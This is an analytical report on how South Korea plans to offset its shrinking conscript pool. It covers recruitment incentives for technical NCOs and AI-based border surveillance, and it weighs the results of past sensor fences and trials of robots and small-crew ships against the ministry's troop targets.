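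The ministry seems to have won this argument. When Lee promoted the proposal again in August, Yi described the choice as 18 to 21 months as a conscript or four to five years as a technical NCO. In an October speech, Lee mentioned a shorter and a longer option but did not give their lengths. Neither account includes an explicit decision to drop the 10-month term. If it has been dropped, selective enlistment no longer poses its largest threat to troop numbers. 이 (2026) reports in *대통령 띄운 ‘선택 모병제’… 靑 “연내 발표, 2027년 시행”* that the presidential office intends to settle the details by the end of 2026, start the system in 2027 and adjust it based on early results.

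Longer terms of service would help the military maintain more troops from a small generation. A man who serves four and a half years contributes three times as much to troop numbers as one who serves 18 months. The ministry would need about 11,000 recruits a year to maintain 50,000 technical NCOs on four-and-a-half-year terms. The same number of recruits each year, serving 18 months as conscripts, would maintain fewer than 17,000 troops.

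Finding 11,000 recruits would be difficult. In 2040, that number would equal about 8% of the men turning 20, though women could fill some of the places. The military would need these recruits on top of its other officers and NCOs, and it currently takes in only about half the new NCOs it plans for.

Yang Uk told Yi that demographic decline would make troop levels hard to maintain even with a system based more on recruitment. The objection also applies to the smaller force the ministry plans, because the plan requires 40,000 more career personnel from a generation with far fewer young men.

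Lee Il-woo of the Korea Defense Network, a private defense group, doubts that young men want the job. Applications for short-term NCO posts are already low, and Lee says many young men would prefer starting a civilian career sooner to giving up their freedom for a junior NCO's pay. The new posts would not require a shorter commitment, since ordinary NCOs already sign up for four years, so pay and prospects will have to attract the recruits.

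The ministry plans to raise the pay of the most junior NCOs to about 40 million won a year by 2029, and Ahn expects senior NCOs to earn 60 to 70 million. It is also planning large apartment complexes in cities for military families. Its spokesperson, Jung Binna, said in June that the ministry was designing a plan to link technical NCOs' service to careers after discharge.

경향신문, a Seoul daily, reports that the promised better treatment for NCOs will probably cost trillions of won. Paying 50,000 technical NCOs 40 million won each would cost 2 trillion won a year, just under 3% of the 73 trillion won defense budget that Lee announced in October. Some of that money would replace what the military already pays for similar posts, so South Korea can probably afford it.

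Higher pay may not be enough. An expert quoted by 경향신문 said that Taiwan filled its volunteer force only after raising pay to twice the starting salary of university graduates. Germany ended its draft in 2011 and set a goal of 203,000 troops by 2025, but had only 184,000 in May 2022. South Korea has one advantage over both, because a man who turns down an NCO post must still serve at least 18 months. He is therefore choosing between 18 months and four or five years of service.

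The career promise may also work against the ministry's wish for a more experienced force. If technical NCOs can move easily into good civilian jobs, many will leave at the end of their first term, and the military will have to train replacements. South Korean industry was already short of about 40,000 technical workers at the end of 2024, according to a government survey cited by 송. As the generation entering the labor market shrinks, companies will compete with the military for the same young people.

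## Trials and expert views on replacing soldiers with machines

The clearest test of whether machines can replace South Korean soldiers is at the general outposts (GOPs), the guard positions along the fence south of the Demilitarized Zone. In April 2026 Ahn announced that AI-based surveillance would let the military cut the number of guards there from about 22,000 to about 6,000. Most of the ministry's other AI plans include no estimate of how many soldiers they would save.

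### The general outpost plan

Soldiers now keep a continuous watch along the fence. Under the plan, AI software would search sensor data for signs of an intruder, and mobile troops would respond to its alarms. 송 reports that the ministry would review operations at each stage and that the number of guards would reach 6,000 around 2040.

The Army described the necessary reorganization to the National Assembly in October 2026. *육군 'GOP 경비여단' 창설 추진...군단별 DMZ경계작전 일원화* (박, 2026) reports that the Army will first form guard groups in the frontline divisions and then guard brigades at corps level. Each brigade's only duty would be to guard its corps's stretch of the border.

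The 16,000 posts are about 16% of the planned cut of roughly 100,000 troops, so even if the plan fully succeeds, other measures would have to cover the remaining 84,000 or so. The net reduction in posts could be below 16,000, because the sensors will need technicians and it is unclear whether the 6,000 includes the mobile troops.

Some accounts make the potential reduction in troops look much larger. Stars and Stripes (2026) quotes Ahn as saying that the country can no longer have "hundreds of thousands of troops" standing along the border, but Ahn's own count is 22,000. Korea Pro's *Artificial intelligence takes center stage in South Korea’s defense strategy* (2024) puts the number of troops guarding the border at about 100,000, which probably includes whole frontline units.

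Korea Pro also reports a military projection that a company of about 100 soldiers could do the work of a battalion of about 500. The resulting reduction depends on the starting number. At the projected ratio, 22,000 guards could be reduced by 17,600, which is close to Ahn's target, and 100,000 troops by 80,000, though many of those troops probably do jobs that a camera cannot take over.

### The first sensor fence

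The military has already tried to replace guards with sensors on the border with North Korea. It installed the existing equipment to make up for cuts in frontline units, according to Yang's *15.9km of Frontline Science-based Surveillance Network Not Restored*. The 2012 plan was to spend about 150 billion won by 2015. The Korea Times' *Proposed border security system shows high test failure rate* (2012) reported a series of malfunctions and breakdowns in early tests. The project had become urgent because a North Korean soldier had just climbed several rows of barbed wire and knocked on a barracks door before any South Korean soldier noticed him.

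The existing system works much like the one Ahn proposes, but without the AI. Sensors raise an alarm when a person or animal crosses or cuts the fence, and a unit on five-minute standby goes to check, according to Asia Economy's *Deployment of Inspection Team Related to Vietnam on the Eastern Front*.

The forward area modernization system has been unreliable. Yang, in *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective*, reports 2,749 malfunctions and errors between September 2015 and August 2020, or 1.5 a day. The Joint Chiefs of Staff studied false alarms from February to June 2020 and found an average of one every four and a half minutes, or 320 a day, at each company outpost. Birds or strong wind could set them off. Soldiers who hear that many false alarms will struggle to take any one of them seriously.

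Yang adds that the Joint Chiefs did this study to justify a 270 billion won replacement system, so they had a reason to make the old one look bad. But even if they overstated the number of false alarms tenfold, each outpost would still have had 32 a day.

In November 2020, a North Korean man climbed the fence on the eastern front, and the fence's sensor did not go off. Soldiers were watching through thermal cameras, but troops were slow to respond. The military had also left 15.9 kilometers of sensor fence unrepaired since heavy rain that August.

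In other crossings, the equipment worked, but soldiers failed to spot the person crossing. Military surveillance equipment recorded a defector seven times as he returned to the North in July 2020, but sentries mistook him for debris floating in the river, according to Yang, in *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment During Defection to North Korea*. Another returning defector appeared in five camera recordings while climbing the fence, but the soldiers watching the screens did not notice. He also set off warning lights and a siren, but the team sent to investigate missed footprints in the snow, according to DMZ War's *RoK Response to DMZ Crosser Revealed as Boondoogle*, a blog post that draws on a press report.

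AI should help most when the cameras record an intruder but tired soldiers overlook the images. It will not repair a storm-damaged fence, and it would not have found the footprints. The new plan also depends even more on the troops who respond to the alarm.

These incidents may give too bleak a picture, because failures are more likely to make news than routine detections. ABC News' *How did North Korean soldiers wander across the world's most heavily guarded* describes breaches of the southern side as very rare and usually detected quickly, though no such record would include crossings that nobody noticed.

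### Trials of AI surveillance

The ministry turned to AI partly because of these failures. Months after soldiers were slow to catch a North Korean man crossing the border, it announced a trial of AI monitoring in the 22nd Division's area, NK News reported in *South Korea to install AI system at border after security breach embarrassment*. The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), which buys South Korea's weapons, also used a fast-track process to acquire a rail-mounted robot and an AI system that analyzes video and sound, according to Dominguez and Cazalet's *South Korea to deploy rail-mounted robot, AI-based surveillance systems*.

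In February 2022 the ministry decided to add radar and sound sensors to one frontline division and then extend them to every outpost, Aju Daily reported. The 5th Division became the main testbed that year. By 2024 it reportedly had cameras that travel along the fence on rails, radar that can see through foliage, and thermal cameras with AI that distinguishes people from animals. Korea Pro notes that the division's mix of mountains and flat ground makes it a good place to collect AI training data.

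The next step, described in The Korea Times' *S. Korea to strengthen border surveillance with AI technology* (2024), was to replace outdated equipment at some other outposts. Janes, a defense publisher, reports that contractors finished installing new thermal cameras in December 2024. DAPA says the cameras have reduced problems caused by false alarms, but this is weak evidence because it is a general claim from the buyer. DAPA had earlier declined to give Janes more information about the cameras.

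The most specific result is a false alarm rate of 1%, which officials cite from a policy study, according to Korea Pro. This probably means that the system raises an alarm for 1% of harmless events, such as a passing deer. It is unlikely to mean that 1% of alarms are false, because real crossings are so rare that nearly every alarm from any sensitive system will be false. If AI screened out 99% of the old fence's 320 daily false alarms, each company outpost would be left with about three, few enough for soldiers to check them all properly.

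That would be a big improvement, but the false alarm rate does not measure how many intruders the system misses. A system can produce few false alarms simply because it is insensitive.

The reported results also measure detection rather than staffing. To measure how many soldiers the system replaces, the Army would have to guard a stretch of fence with the smaller force through every season, stage crossings, and count how many succeeded. It would also have to include technicians and response troops in its staffing total. The first division guard groups would be a good place to do this. Even a good result would apply only to peacetime, when the cameras are not being shelled.

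Computing power could also be a problem. The military estimates that it needs about 50,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, but it has only about 1% of that number, according to Asia Economy's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them*. Its two main data centers have room for 729 between them, security rules forbid it to use private cloud services, and new underground centers would cost more than 2 trillion won. Asia Economy presents the shortage as a reason to doubt the outpost plan, but it is a more serious problem for the ministry's wider ambitions. The estimate of 50,000 appears to cover all the military's AI, and surveillance of one fence probably needs only a small part of that.

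### Robots in army units

An Army pilot brigade tests manned-unmanned teaming as part of the Army Tiger modernization program. *Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support* (Hwang, 2026) describes one combat experiment in which soldiers worked with two four-legged robots and an unmanned ground vehicle. Drones and robots would enter minefields or rugged terrain before people. This could save lives, but it does not necessarily reduce the size of the unit, since the same soldiers follow the robots in. Hwang does not say how many posts would be saved.

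Work on support units is at an earlier stage. In April 2026 the Army Logistics Command was still choosing an institute to study robots for maintenance, supply, transport, ammunition handling, medical services and military police. The institute will have to identify uses, set performance requirements and estimate when the technology could be ready. Another command is studying AI and unmanned systems for rear-area units, with projections about 30 years ahead.

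By August the Army had also commissioned a study of maintenance robots, software that predicts breakdowns, automated warehouses and drone delivery. Some of these systems were already being tested, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Güney Kore ordusu, personel sayısının azalmasıyla yapay zeka ve robotik teknolojilerine yöneliyor*, which summarizes a Korea Herald report. Such tests can show that a robot moves a crate or that software spots a worn part, but to measure how many soldiers the systems could replace, the Army would have to compare a depot's staffing before and after their introduction.

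Support work may still be one of the better places to find savings. Warehouses are more predictable than battlefields, and civilian companies have already developed much of the technology. Office work could shrink too. The Army plans to turn all its units into AI-based "smart units" by 2034, where a single device would handle personnel and supply paperwork, fly drones and process targets, according to 오 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 육군, 2034년까지 전 부대 'AI 스마트부대' 전환*.

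The ministry opened a center in October 2026 to train humanoid and multilegged robots for mine clearance, bomb disposal and chemical reconnaissance (Jhoo, 2026, *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*). Kang Shin-chul, by then the defense minister, called the ministry's AI centers a "first step". The robots' intended jobs are very dangerous but require few soldiers compared with guarding or supply, so robots that did them well would reduce casualties more than the number of soldiers needed.

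### Smaller crews at sea

Personnel savings can be counted more directly on ships, because each has a fixed crew. The defense company Hanwha Systems has proposed a patrol ship of about 2,400 tons with a crew of 34, less than half the crew of comparable foreign ships, according to Defense Talks' *Fewer Sailors, Smarter Ships*. Automated systems would handle much of the work of propulsion, surveillance, weapons and damage control.

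The ship is designed for a crew of 34, but no navy has yet shown that a crew that small can run it through a long patrol, let alone keep it afloat after a missile hit. In the article, Ju Hyung Kim, who heads a defense think tank affiliated with the National Assembly, recommends the ship for patrols and peacetime missions, which would free larger warships for combat.

If the design works, each ship would need at least 34 fewer sailors than a comparable one, or about 1,000 fewer across 30 ships. That is small next to a cut of 100,000 troops, but naval specialists take a long time to train, so needing one fewer of them may help more than needing one fewer conscript. Kim expects automation to change sailors' work rather than eliminate it, with fewer conventional technicians and more people who can code and analyze data.

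### Arguments for substitution

The basic argument for replacing soldiers with machines is that much military work is repetitive and dangerous. Song (송) describes unmanned systems taking over surveillance, reconnaissance and transport while people concentrate on judgment and command. Guarding a fence suits this arrangement because the location is fixed, intruders are rare, and people are bad at watching an empty screen for hours.

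Shin Seung-ki, a senior analyst at KIDA, told Korea Pro that AI surveillance could significantly reduce the number of troops watching the border. Shin also thinks it could reduce errors from fatigue if it meets military standards and passes evaluations. Yang Uk called surveillance a "logical starting point" because the military already has plenty of surveillance data, and favored introducing AI gradually. Choi Gi-il, a defense professor at Sangji University, wants the military to keep retraining frontline systems on new data and to use them as an aid to commanders.

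None of the three estimated how many soldiers a given system would replace. Their views support trying AI at the fence but don't help much in choosing between 6,000 guards and, say, 12,000.

Other experts argue for machines on the grounds that soldiers will be scarce. Eun-ho Kang, a former head of DAPA, writes in KEI's *The Future of U.S.-South Korea Defense Industry Cooperation on AI and Cybersecurity* that a force built on manpower will be unsustainable if troop numbers fall to about 350,000. Jang Won-joon, a professor at Jeonbuk National University, told Stars and Stripes that population decline will inevitably put pressure on such a force. Both are probably right, but a shortage of troops is not evidence that machines can do soldiers' work.

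The argument that the military needs AI is stronger for guarding the Demilitarized Zone. Siow reports in *South Korea's birth rate battles erode its military might* that Jin Hwal-min, a political scientist at Chonnam National University, considers the shortage of troops to patrol the zone the most pressing problem. If the military cannot keep 22,000 guards there anyway, AI only has to make a smaller force more effective.

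### Operators, networks and terrain

The most practical objection is that unmanned systems need people too. 송 cites the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that requires a pilot, a sensor operator, a ground control station, satellite links and maintenance staff. In June 2026 the US Marine Corps created its first battalion dedicated to maintaining large drones. People also have to deal with lost signals and mistaken targets.

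The Reaper is an extreme case, and a fixed camera on a fence needs much less attention. But the technicians who maintain the cameras will be harder to find than the conscripts the cameras replace. 송 reports that South Korean industry was short roughly 40,000 technical workers at the end of 2024, including 6,561 in software.

Networks are another weakness. North Korean jamming of GPS, the satellite navigation system, rose from 39 incidents in 2023 to 578 in 2024, according to Kelleher (2025). Jamming threatens drones more than fixed cameras, which do not rely on GPS for their location. *South Korean military cyber attacks hit record 19,000 cases in 2025* (IntelliNews, 2026) reports that the military recorded about 19,000 attempted cyberattacks that year, of which 18,792 were attempts to break into websites. The total is therefore a poor measure of the danger to surveillance or weapons.

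Yang reported in *GOP and Coastal Border Security Systems Were Both Inadequate* that, according to the opposition lawmaker Ha Tae-kyung, a military inspection had found malicious code designed to steal secrets in coastal surveillance equipment from a Chinese company. With fewer guards on the fence, an attacker would gain more by disabling or deceiving the cameras.

Asia Economy's *Conscription or Volunteer System* (2024) argues that Korea's mountains will leave the military badly short of troops even after it deploys AI and unmanned systems. This is plausible, since ridges block radio signals and lines of sight, and steep ground is hard for vehicles to cross. But the article doesn't measure this effect. The 5th Division's terrain includes mountains, so the Army could compare how well the sensors work in the mountains and on flat ground.

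In *Even in the AI era, a strong military is essential*, the columnist Koo Bon-young (2026) makes the broadest case against cutting the guards. Koo points out that the United States and Israel overwhelmed Iran with missiles and air power but could not force it to surrender without troops to occupy territory. This is a good argument for keeping an infantry, but it is less relevant to how many soldiers should guard a fence.

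Koo's other example is closer to the outpost plan. In 2023, Israel relied on a fence fitted with sensors and moved many of its guards to the West Bank. Hamas then broke through and killed more than 1,000 people. North Korea is far stronger than Hamas. Koo quotes Joo Eun-sik, head of the Institute for National Security Strategy: "AI can assist in surveillance, but it cannot fully replace humans."

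The Israeli case shows that a sensor fence can fail when too few troops are close enough to respond. It doesn't show that South Korea needs 22,000 guards, because other units are stationed behind the outposts and would do most of the fighting in an invasion. The number and speed of those reserves probably matter more than the number of soldiers at the fence. Koo, who partly accepts this, supports more AI surveillance but asks the government first to upgrade the cameras and secure routes for second-line troops to reach the fence.

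Ahn answered such criticism on Facebook, where he wrote that the cuts would come in phases up to 2040 and that nobody need fear a reduction "tomorrow", TASS's *South Korea to pivot to AI border surveillance amid baby shortage* reported. The phased schedule doesn't settle whether 6,000 guards would be enough, but it leaves time to find out. The draft pool hardly shrinks before 2035, so population decline does not force the ministry to remove guards before it has tested the system.

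### The 500,000-troop threshold

The ministry's plans are hard to reconcile with its own readiness benchmark of about 500,000 troops. It is unclear whether that benchmark accounts for new technology.

Whether automation could lower the threshold depends on how the threshold was calculated. If it is based on today's equipment, successful automation could lower it. If it already counts the drones and sensors that the ministry expects to buy, those machines cannot also justify a force smaller than the threshold.

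In September 2025, Ahn had already set the goal of 350,000 combat troops by 2040, with the remaining work outsourced, according to Asia Economy's *Ahn Gyu-baek*. That is 150,000 below the threshold of 500,000. Either the ministry expects machines, contractors and civilians to reduce the number of troops it needs by that much, or it is prepared to accept a force it would now consider too small. If the outpost plan works fully, it would account for about a tenth of the difference.
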